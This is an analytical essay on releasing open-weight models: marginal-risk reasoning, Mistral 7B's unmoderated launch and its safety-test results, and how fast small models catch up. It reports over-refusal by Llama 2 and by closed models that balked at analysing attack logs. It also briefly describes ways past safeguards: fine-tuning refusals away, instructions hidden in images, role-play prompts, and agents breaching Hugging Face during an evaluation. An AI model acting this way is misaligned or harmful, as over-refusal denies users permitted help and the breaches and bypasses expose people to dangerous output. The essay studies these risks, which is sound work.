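| Test | Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
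|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |

Meta made an argument about marginal risk, concluding that Glimmer was roughly in line with other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, and so was "unlikely to materially enable new threats".

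Let S be everything already available to the public, including other models, search engines and textbooks, and let H(S) be the harm we should expect when people have S. The marginal risk of publishing a model m is then

Δ(m) = H(S + m) − H(S)

If people would cause 40 units of some harm in a year with today's tools, and 41 if a new model were also public, the model's marginal risk is 1 unit. A model can give alarming answers and still add little risk if a malicious person could get the same answers elsewhere. Marginal risk can even be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

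To estimate the risk a model adds, a developer has to choose a particular threat and ask what stops people from carrying it out today. If the obstacle is getting hold of a chemical, a model that explains the chemistry better may change nothing. The developer also has to consider existing defences, and whether the model makes the harmful act cheaper or easier for people with less skill. For example, GPT-2's fake reviews took less expertise to produce, which a developer would miss by judging only how hard they were to spot.

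The argument is fairly convincing for Glimmer in chemistry and biology. The most relevant comparison is with Gemma and Qwen, since someone with one graphics card can run those but would struggle to run a much larger model. Glimmer scored below Gemma on virology and chemistry. It scored above both Gemma and Qwen on laboratory procedures, coming within two points of Kimi K3, so it may add some capability there. Meta also ran tests aimed at the practical obstacles that stop real attackers, and these again gave a rating of moderate or lower.

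Meta did not make the same comparison for cyberattacks, and its advertising makes that omission more noticeable. Glimmer scored 75.5 on MCP Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools, compared with 62.5 for Qwen and 54.2 for Gemma. It trailed Qwen on a test of work in a computer terminal, 51.7 to 60.7. But a developer that presents a model as a clear advance in one skill can't also point to weaker public models to show that this skill adds no risk.

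The formula does not include model size. A very large model may have a low marginal risk if a stronger one is already public. Muse Spark Open, for example, scored 76.4 on a coding test where Kimi K3 scored 85. If a small model is the first with some dangerous ability that people can run at home, its marginal risk may be high. The argument therefore supports opening a small model only when the same people can already use a comparable one.

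### What happens over a series of releases

As with GPT-2, each release raises the baseline for the next. Adding up the marginal risks of n releases gives the total increase:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ = H(Sₙ) − H(S₀)

Here S₀ is what was public before the first release, and Sₙ is what is public after the last. If every developer accepts a marginal risk of up to 1, twenty releases can raise the yearly harm from 40 to 60 without anyone breaking the rule or deciding that 60 is acceptable.

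The order of publication also affects how much risk a release adds. Suppose two equally capable models would each add 10 units of risk if published alone. The first one published adds 10, and the second adds almost nothing. If each developer expects the other to publish soon anyway, both may conclude that their own release makes no difference, even though the two releases together add 10. Something similar can happen when a single developer releases a series of slightly stronger models, because each adds little risk beyond the last but the increases accumulate.

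The baseline can rise quickly, judging by Google DeepMind's scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 42.4%. The smallest Gemma 4, which is designed to use about as much memory as a 2-billion-parameter model, scored 43.4%, and the 31-billion-parameter version scored 84.3%. The smallest Gemma 4 also beat the largest Gemma 3 at competitive programming (44.0% against 29.1%), though it did worse on multilingual questions. Part of the gain came from the Gemma 4 models working through each problem at length before answering. These tests don't measure danger, but they show how much added capability a developer accepts if it compares each new model only with the latest public ones, as Meta did when it compared Glimmer with Gemma 4 rather than Gemma 3.

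Defenders of open release reasonably reply that a developer can only decide about its own model. If ten comparable models are already public, withholding an eleventh doesn't reduce what attackers can do, and it deprives everyone else of something useful. We can judge from the running total how dangerous the situation has become, but not whether a particular release would make it worse.

Developers can also point out that defenders benefit from each release, which a count of harms alone would leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models treated the material as potentially malicious. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*.

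The reply is strongest for a model that trails the public ones in every relevant skill. It is weaker for a model that leads its size class in something, because the next developer will cite that model as the baseline. These decisions are also less separate than the reply implies. Google and Meta each release a series of models and can estimate what their own series will add over two years. A developer could also keep S fixed at some past date, or set a ceiling on total risk that no marginal comparison can override. OpenAI's researchers made a similar point about absolute risk when they studied gpt-oss.

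In August 2026, the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, two sources told Reuters. That weakens an argument a defender might make, that the total is a matter for governments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called in July for safety tests of all "sufficiently capable models, open and closed". His criterion is capability rather than size, as Meta's was for Spark.

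### Do small models provide most of the research benefit?

Some AI safety researchers have made a stronger version of the research argument that Meta gave for LLaMA. Researchers outside the large companies need a model's weights for some of their most useful work. With the weights, they can observe the model's internal calculations, retrain it however they like, and study a version that doesn't refuse requests. But they seem to do much of this work on fairly small models. After DeepSeek released the very large R1 and V3, safety researchers apparently made little use of the full versions. They worked more with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and with QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team.

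If that is right, a developer can keep its largest model closed and still provide most of the research benefit by publishing its best small one. The risk from small models would also come later, since a large model will probably be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon before a small one can. Until then, the public gets much of the benefit of open models with little risk. This is a better argument for treating small models differently than any in the release documents, because it includes the benefits at each size as well as the risks.

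However, this argument supports opening small models only for a limited time, because its proponents accept that small models will also reach the dangerous level, somewhat later. They also expect large open models to become more valuable for research as the software for working with them improves. Some researchers already use models with 70 billion parameters. The claim about what researchers use is based on impressions, and a proper count of published papers could show that it is wrong.

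The main question is therefore how long the delay lasts, and Meta's figures suggest that it may be short. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Gemma 4 31B was 4.5 percentage points behind Kimi K3, which Reuters described as rivalling the top American systems. A multiple-choice or written test does not measure how much a model would help a weapons programme, and the remaining gap could matter more in a laboratory than it does on the test. Still, a developer that relies on this argument needs to test each new small model instead of assuming that the delay will last.

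Defenders may benefit less from small models than researchers do, because someone responding to an attack wants the most capable model that will do the job. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, which comes from a line of large models. In Google DeepMind's chart, the earlier GLM-5 is among the models much larger than Gemma 4.

Researchers who favour opening small models also suggest making them safer by removing virology, or even all biology, from their training data. A developer should lose less by doing this with a small model, because customers who want broad knowledge will usually choose a large one, and many small models specialise in mathematics or programming. As with Phi-1.5, the safety would come from the data rather than the model's size.

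Some customers would care, because removing all biology knowledge from a model could spoil uses such as Yale's cancer research with Gemma. Removing only virology would do less harm. Developers do not seem to have removed much biology knowledge yet. Glimmer, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 all scored about 85% or higher on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons.

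## What happened when Mistral 7B was released without moderation?

Meta tested Muse Glimmer for dangerous abilities before publishing it and reported the results. When the French start-up Mistral AI published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it at first told the public nothing about the model's safety. Within days, people were arguing about whether a company should publish a chat model that answers most harmful requests.

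### The release

Mistral first shared the model by tweeting a BitTorrent link. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, this made the model essentially impossible to remove from the internet.

Mistral AI announced its 7.3-billion-parameter model in *Mistral 7B* (2023) and said that people could use it "without restrictions" under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company released a base model and a chat version, Instruct, which it had fine-tuned on public datasets. It described Instruct as a "quick demonstration" of how easily people could adapt the base model. Instruct had no "moderation mechanism", and Mistral said it looked forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails.

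404 Media checked an archived copy of the page and found that Mistral added that warning only after Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, had tweeted examples of the model's answers. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) also report in *XSTest* that Mistral added the warning shortly after they sent the company the unsafe answers.

Mistral AI explained why it favoured open models in a second post, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). It argued that developers with the weights can set their own guardrails and tone instead of accepting a provider's "choices and biases", and it expected open models to help public institutions check AI systems for flaws. It presented small size as an advantage in speed and cost, not safety. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later told the investor Elad Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that people were already building on Meta's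 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which "wasn't good enough", so Mistral set out to make a better model of that size.

### What did the testers find?

Röttger's first list contained 178 questions with the model's answers, and 404 Media tried questions of its own. The model gave detailed answers about murder, suicide and making illegal drugs, and described supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing. It sometimes refused, but inconsistently. It explained how to attack a stranger, but when 404 Media asked about hurting a spouse, it declined and suggested a therapist. 404 Media named the base model, but the answers probably came from Instruct, the version Röttger and colleagues tested for their paper.

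For that paper, researchers wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 similar questions that are dangerous. They read every answer themselves and sorted them into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

| Model | Dangerous questions fully answered | Safe questions refused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 64% | 1.6% |
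| Mistral 7B Instruct with guardrail prompt | 3.5% | 18.8% |
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 0% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 8.4% |

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to steer the model. Mistral's guardrail prompt is four sentences asking the model to be caring and truthful and to avoid harmful content. Röttger and colleagues report that Mistral created it after they had shared their results. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper that followed in October, claimed that with this prompt the model declined all 175 harmful questions in Mistral's own test. But in the outside test, seven of the 200 dangerous questions still got full answers, including instructions for theft and fraud. The model also refused to argue for discrimination against some groups but readily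 argued for it against others.

The guardrail prompt lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.84 to 6.58. Jiang and colleagues also showed that Mistral 7B could act as a moderator by classifying questions and answers as acceptable or not. On Mistral's own test set, 99.4% of the material the model passed was acceptable, and it wrongly rejected 4.4% of acceptable material. Both safeguards work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them.

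Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SimpleSafetyTests*, compared Mistral 7B with other models. They gave 15 models 100 prompts about suicide and self-harm, violence, illegal goods, fraud and child abuse. Röttger worked on this test too, so it is not fully independent of the first. These are the results for the 11 open models, without a system prompt:

| Open model | Parameters | Unsafe answers |
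|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 37% |
| Zephyr-α | 7 billion | 9% |
| StableLM | 7 billion | 23% |
| Zephyr-β | 7 billion | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 49% |
| OASST | 12 billion | 60% |
| Dolly v2 | 12 billion | 69% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 24% |
| Wizard-Mega | 13 billion | 50% |
| Falcon | 40 billion | 1% |

Mistral 7B often gave unsafe answers, but three larger open models did so more often. Size doesn't predict the rate of unsafe answers, which ranged from 0% to 69% among models with 12 or 13 billion parameters. Later training seems to matter much more. Both versions of Zephyr are derived from Mistral 7B, yet one gave four times as many unsafe answers as the other. With Mistral's guardrail prompt, Mistral 7B's rate fell to 10%.

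Both tests measured whether a model would answer, not whether its answer would help anyone commit a crime. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate. A small model might well give worse instructions than a large one, and these tests would not have detected the difference.

### "It was not a mistake"

Mensch replied to the criticism in early October at a conference run by the news site Sifted. "It was not a mistake," he said, as reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared the model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He thought the best route to safety was to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it about what to answer. He held "the application maker" responsible for safe distribution and said companies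 like Mistral should supply the tools.

This division of labour makes sense for a bank building a customer-service assistant, because the bank knows what its customers may ask and has its own reasons to block answers about bombs. It makes much less sense when someone downloads the model to plan a crime, because that person is also the application maker. The comparison with programming languages has a similar weakness, since writing malware in a programming language takes skill, whereas a chat model answers questions in plain English.

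Röttger mainly objected that Mistral had not been open about safety. He told 404 Media that the company had either run no safety tests or not published them, and that a company wanting to share an unmoderated model should have been "explicit about that from the get go". Mistral had raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, and he thought a company that well funded had a responsibility to be open about safety, especially when it offered its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety in mind. The late notice addressed part of this complaint. The October paper addressed a little more, but it reported only the model's success with the guardrail prompt, not how often the model complied with harmful requests without it.

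### Which arguments depended on size?

Defenders of the release pointed out that anyone with the weights can train refusals away, and argued that adding refusals to the chat version would change little because the base model was public too. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* describes the model as a pretrained base model that "therefore" has no moderation. In December 2023 the researcher Eric Hartford fine-tuned the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral's next and larger open model, on data with the refusals removed. DailyAI reported that the resulting chatbot helped with requests that ChatGPT would decline.

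Neither argument depends on size, as Hartford's use of a larger model shows. If the arguments justify leaving refusals out of a 7-billion-parameter model, they justify it for any open model. They also cover only people who want harmful answers and will work to get them, but someone in distress may be using an app whose builder never changed the defaults. In the test by Vidgen and colleagues, Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 11 of the 20 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

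Adding refusals would also have taken little data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made models like LLaMA substantially safer without much loss of ability. Too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless questions, as Llama 2 did when asked how to stop a computer process. But Mistral had options between that and a model that answers nearly everything.

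Another defence was that the model only repeats what is already on the internet. 404 Media accepted this, but noted that when someone asks Google how to kill his wife, the first result is a domestic violence hotline. The same defence would apply to a much larger model if its answers were also available elsewhere.

Some defenders of the release pointed to the model's small size. One commenter on Slashdot's *$260 Million AI Startup Releases 'Unmoderated' Chatbot Via Torrent* played it down because the model had only 7 billion parameters. This argument has some merit. Jiang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B reasoned about as well as a Llama 2 model more than three times its size, but on tests of knowledge it matched one only 1.9 times its size. They thought its small number of parameters limited how many facts it could store. Someone looking for obscure technical details would therefore probably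 get less from it than from a larger model.

However, most of the questions that caused the controversy could be answered without obscure facts. A model needs little specialised knowledge to write a scam email or encourage self-harm. People also disagreed about whether Mistral 7B was small. Röttger called it "a big model", and Mistral advertised it as the most powerful model for its size.

Mensch himself relied on a broader claim. He told Gil in 2024 that generating text is "never an enabler of very harmful behavior", that fears about biological weapons lacked evidence, and that propagandists have more trouble spreading misinformation than writing it. He considered fake voices and images more worrying. The same year he told TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models". His argument doesn't depend on the presumption about small models, because it would make a large text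 model as safe to publish as a small one.

The release of Mistral 7B is weak evidence of a norm that small models can do without safeguards, because one company's release doesn't show how others made their decisions. Developers had not agreed on a norm. Meta had trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that refused everything in the test by Vidgen and colleagues, while other developers published models of similar size with no safeguards.

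### What did Mistral do afterwards?

Mistral mostly built tools for application makers, as Mensch had said it should. It made the guardrail prompt an optional setting in its API and was still offering it with the same wording in early 2025. In November 2024 it launched a filter that sorts text into nine categories, such as hate, self-harm and dangerous or criminal content, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024). Mistral also uses the filter in its own chatbot, Le Chat. The filter runs on a fine-tuned version of Ministral 8B, one of Mistral's small models, according to Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024). By March 2026 developers could also write their own moderation rules into each request, as described in Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*.

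These tools help a company that wants a well-behaved product, but they don't restrain someone running the weights at home, and Mistral did not claim that they would. In October 2025, Mistral still wrote in its documentation, *Model weights*, that its open models were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for themselves.

That statement covered open models of every size, and the licences listed beside it did not depend on size either. Mistral let people use the large Mixtral 8x22B for any purpose, but released the much smaller Ministral 8B under a research licence. The programmer Simon Willison noted that this licence barred commercial use unless a company negotiated a separate one, and that Mistral was moving its main models back to Apache 2.0. Mistral seems to have chosen licences based on who should pay rather than on which models were dangerous.

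404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* describes posts in which Rinaldo Nazzaro recommended an uncensored model from Mistral to his followers. He did not specify what information they might want from it, so the posts show that he was interested in the model but not that it caused harm. Nobody can count what people do with copies on their own computers, so it is hard to say whether Mistral 7B itself has done much damage.

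In May 2025 Enkrypt AI tested two Mistral models that accept images as well as text. It found them 18 to 40 times more likely than rival models to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, according to Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. The harmful answers came from instructions hidden inside images. Ratios like these can make a low failure rate sound high. For example, a model that fails 4% of the time is 40 times more likely to fail than one that fails 0.1% of the time. Enkrypt also sells AI security products, so it had a commercial interest in alarming results.

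Informal tests in 2026 suggested that Mistral's newer models refused plain harmful requests more often than earlier ones did, but complied when the tester asked them to play a character. This happened with models from 3 billion parameters up to Mistral's largest, so the weakness was not limited to small models. It was also not limited to models that people run themselves. In April 2026, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat repeated state-sponsored disinformation in more than half of the cases in one test, according to OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor.

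## Have small open models overtaken the models once withheld?

On written exams, small open models have overtaken many of the models that companies once withheld or kept behind an API. Since 2024 this has usually taken 9 to 15 months. But small models still recall far fewer obscure facts than large ones, and they trail current large models by more on long tasks than on exams.

### How long small models took to catch up

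The table pairs each restricted model with the first small open model known to match it on a given test. MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of academic subjects than the science test GPQA Diamond. Most scores come from data compiled in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A small open model missing from those data may have matched a restricted model sooner. Alibaba measured the Qwen3.5-9B score itself, as VentureBeat reported.

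| Restricted model | Small open model that matched it | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Copy from Brown University, August 2019 | None (same design) | 6 |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | LLaMA-13B, February 2023 | Standard language tests, reported by Meta | 32 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | EXAONE Deep 7.8B, March 2025 | GPQA Diamond, 62.6 to 31.0 | 21 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | EXAONE Deep 7.8B, March 2025 | GPQA Diamond, 62.6 to 49.0 | 10 |
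| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, May 2025 | MMLU-Pro, 74 to 74 | 12 |
| o1, December 2024 | Qwen3.5-9B, March 2026 | GPQA Diamond, 81.7 to 75.0 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Qwen3.5-9B, March 2026 | GPQA Diamond, 81.7 to 80.0 | 9 |

GPT-2 is a case of copying rather than overtaking, and LLaMA-13B is slightly over the usual limit for a small model.

The 21-month lag for GPT-4 is probably too long. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 30% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, ten months after that version of GPT-4, which scored 31%. One more percentage point would have cut the lag to ten months. GPT-4's score was also not much better than guessing, which earns about 25% because each question has four options.

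Users' votes on Arena separate the two models more clearly. GPT-4 scored 1275 and Llama 3 8B scored 1225, the highest in Epoch AI's data for any model with up to 10 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, passed GPT-4 after 12 months. The data include no Arena scores for the small reasoning models of 2025, so one of them may also have passed GPT-4.

Epoch AI's own estimate of the lag is for models that run on a single top gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. In 2025, it estimated that the best of these matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, also from Epoch AI, puts the lag at "within a year". Such a card can hold models of about 30 billion parameters, so the lag for a model that fits on an ordinary laptop should be somewhat longer. The best open models of any size have trailed the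 best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of overall capability.

The gap between open and closed models used to be wider. In 2023, even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored only 39.9 on a composite of four tests, while OpenAI's API-only GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*.

### Claims about the 2026 models

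Alibaba also compared Qwen3.5-9B with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model about 13 times its size, and reported a lead of 81.7 to 80.1 on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms the 80.1 and shows that the 71.5 some reports give for gpt-oss-120b is the score of the smaller 20b model. The test has 198 questions, so Qwen3.5-9B's lead is about three questions, which could easily be luck.

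On MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in many languages, Alibaba reported a clearer win, 81.2 to 78.2. But OpenAI reported 81.3 for gpt-oss-120b, which would erase the lead. Alibaba's scores for its own model look more dependable. It reported 70.1 on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, and the outside testing company Artificial Analysis measured 69.2 (*Qwen3.5 small models*, 2026). It would be fairer to call the two models level on these tests than to call the small one better, but even that is remarkable for a model that fits on a laptop.

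Google's Gemma 4 E4B, released in April 2026, has 8 billion parameters, of which 4.5 billion count as "effective" because the rest are in tables used only for quick lookups. In Google DeepMind's tests, it scored 69.4% on MMLU Pro, while Gemma 3 27B, released 13 months earlier, scored 67.6%. The smaller model's lead was much bigger in competition mathematics, at 42.5% to 20.8%, probably because Gemma 3 answered without working through the problems first. In independent tests, Artificial Analysis gave E4B 19 points and Gemma 3 27B 10 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests.

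The investor Tom Tunguz went further, writing that E4B "matches GPT-4o" and runs on a phone, 23 months after GPT-4o came out. He relied on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but whether E4B has caught up with GPT-4o depends on the test. E4B beats GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, 58.6% to 49%, but trails it on MMLU-Pro, 69.4% to 74%.

By November 2026 the newest example was Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* lists the model, the company's smallest, at 26.4 billion parameters, with 3.4 billion active, and says it can run on a laptop. Artificial Analysis gave it 20 points on its index. Razzaq's *Thinking Machines Releases Inkling 2 Small, a 594B MoE With 17B Active* reports that the company's earlier Inkling Small, with 276 billion parameters, scored 13 that month. If both scores come from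 the same version of the index, a model with a tenth of the parameters overtook its predecessor in about four months.

Comparing index scores from different months can mislead because Artificial Analysis has made the index harder. Inkling Small had scored 40 in July, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. Gemma 3 27B fell from 25 in Epoch AI's 2025 data to 10 in April 2026. The models themselves had presumably not got worse. Someone who overlooked the change to the index could conclude that Qwen3.5-9B, with 32 points in 2026, was weaker than DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model, with 42 points in 2025.

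### Why small models improved

Developers now train small models on far more text than before. Using the formula C ≈ 6ND, we can compare GPT-3 with Llama 3 8B:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 1,875 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Llama 3 8B is called small because of its parameter count, which is 22 times lower than GPT-3's, but Meta used more than twice as much compute to train it as OpenAI used for GPT-3. A legal threshold based on compute would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one based on parameters.

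Training a small model for this long makes commercial sense. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model takes less computation to run, and if it is widely used, the savings can exceed the extra computation used to train it. But at a fixed model size, more training text brings diminishing returns unless the developer also finds better data or methods.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if an 8-billion-parameter model needs 15 trillion tokens to reach some level this year, a model of the same size would need about 2.5 trillion next year. Better data is probably part of the reason. Microsoft trained its early Phi models on textbook-like data, and its later 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, 57.5% to 49%, seven months after GPT-4o's release. We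 can't tell from the score alone how much the data contributed.

Distillation has a more mixed record. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared several models with their compressed versions and found that distillation and pruning, which deletes parts of a network, usually produced a small model that was worse for its size than the original. Newer methods seem to work better. In January 2025 DeepSeek taught a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason at length, without adding parameters, by training it on worked answers from the much larger R1. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version.

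OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-20b isolate the effect of that reasoning. Users can set the model to low, medium or high effort, which changes how much reasoning it writes before answering but not its parameters. Its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 37.1% at low effort to 72.1% at medium and 91.7% at high. At high effort, it also scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 67.1% for the larger gpt-oss-120b at low effort. A small model can therefore partly make up for its size by reasoning for longer.

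Working longer takes a lot of computation. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 260 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' index, while Alibaba's flagship, with 397 billion parameters, wrote 86 million. The flagship uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the 2N rule it needed roughly 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The small model needed roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁸, about 60% more.

Inkling 2 Mini makes a similar trade-off inside the network, using more computation to save memory. kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini* explains that the model stores 24 layers of parameters but runs the middle 12 three times for each token, so text passes through 48 layers in all. Memory usually determines whether a model fits on a laptop, and someone who wants to use a model without supervision may accept slower answers in order to run it at home.

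### Capability density

Xiao and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a developer gets out of each parameter. They call it capability density:

ρ = N̂ / N

N is the model's actual number of parameters. N̂ is its effective size, the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

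To find N̂, the researchers trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and measured how loss fell as model size and training text grew. These models did little better than guessing on real tests, so the researchers used established open models to work out how test scores rise as loss falls. They could then convert any model's score into a loss and calculate the size of the reference model that would reach that loss.

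The density calculation assumes a reference model trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion will look denser partly because of the extra training. Because density combines extra training, better data and better methods in one number, a high score does not show which of them a developer improved.

Across 29 open base models released since 2023, the highest density at any given time grew exponentially:

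ln(ρ_max) = At + B

With time in days, A was about 0.007, so density doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or about 3.3 months. At that pace, density grows about 12-fold in a year, and a developer could then match a 100-billion-parameter model with one of about 8 billion. Xiao and colleagues give the example of MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024. It had 35% as many parameters as Mistral 7B, released four months earlier, and performed about as well. Some of the researchers worked at ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM.

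The trend describes the best model at any given time on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate changes with the tests and the reference model. Google's progress on MMLU Pro was slower. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 E4B, the number of parameters needed for about the same score fell by a factor of 3.4, or 6 if we count only E4B's effective parameters. If it had halved every 3.3 months, as the trend predicts, it would have fallen by a factor of about 14. Two generations of one company's models can't refute a trend about the best models, but a developer shouldn't use the trend to predict what its own next small model will do.

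### Did the developers train for the tests?

A model can score well on a benchmark because it saw the questions, or very similar ones, during training, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also train a model heavily on the kinds of problems found in popular benchmarks without including the actual questions. Epoch AI suspects that small open models are especially likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, and warns that the lag in real use may be longer than the 6 to 12 months it estimated.

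*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares when closed and open models first reached the same scores on 17 tests. It found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones.

This is what we would expect if developers of open models trained for the public tests, but other explanations are possible. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may degrade the models' performance. A few of the private tests may also favour closed models, whose developers have had more exposure to the questions. The analysis covers open models of every size, so it can't show that the problem is worse among small ones.

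Xiaomi's MiMo, with 7.8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond in June 2025 by 60.6% to 49%, but lost to it on MMLU-Pro by 58.6% to 74%. Contamination could explain this, as could a legitimate decision to focus on science and mathematics, or a small model's lack of general knowledge. Whatever the cause, a developer who quoted only the GPQA result would mislead readers about how the two models compare. It is safer to treat the lags in the table as minimum estimates of how long small models take to catch up overall.

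### Reasoning fits into a small model better than facts do

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether small models had improved at recalling isolated facts, such as the year a particular university opened, as quickly as they had improved at exams. A model cannot work out such a fact by reasoning, and knowing it helps with hardly anything else, whereas a method for solving equations works on millions of problems.

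He wrote and collected 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, many about founding dates or the work of little-known computer scientists, and removed those a model could answer by reasoning. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size predicted the share of correct answers well (R² = 0.91). For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted this share better than the active number, which makes sense if a fact has to be stored even when the model isn't using it.

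Li then checked whether newer models knew more than older ones of the same size. If recall had followed the density trend, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern in Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter models. From one generation to the next, the score on the Intelligence Index rose from 18 to 27, but accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose only from 12.7% to 12.8%. When the newer model did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 80% of the time instead of declining. Small size does not make this inevitable, since Google's E4B did better than the 31-billion-parameter model in the same family on the test's overall score, which penalises wrong answers.

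According to earlier research that Li cites, a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, Llama 3 8B can hold at most 2 to 4 GB of facts, and GPT-3 could hold 44 to 88 GB. GPT-3 may have stored far less than that, because it was trained on comparatively little text. Even so, a small model that beats GPT-3 on exams could store less information than a well-trained large model about specialized topics, such as an obscure laboratory procedure.

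This matters for misuse because a person who follows confident but wrong instructions is likely to fail, and someone without expertise may not notice the error. Such errors protect the public less when the person can look things up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, gpt-oss-20b scored 10.9% on its own and 17.3% with tools such as web search. The 120b model, which is six times larger, scored 14.9% without tools, so adding tools improved the small model's score more than the increase in size did.

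Li's questions are about harmless trivia, and his finding shows a limit on the total knowledge a small model can store. It doesn't establish a limit for any one dangerous topic, because a developer could train a small model to store more about chemistry or virology and less about other subjects.

### Exams and long tasks

A four-point gap between two models on an exam can become a 46-point gap on a long task. An exam question usually takes one good answer, but a task such as breaking into a network takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a 20-step task about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed only about 36% of the time.

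Google DeepMind's figures for Gemma 4 show a gap that widens in this way:

| Test | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 69.4% | 85.2% |
| Tau2 (conversations that require using tools) | 42.2% | 76.9% |
| MRCR (finding details in a very long text) | 25.4% | 66.4% |

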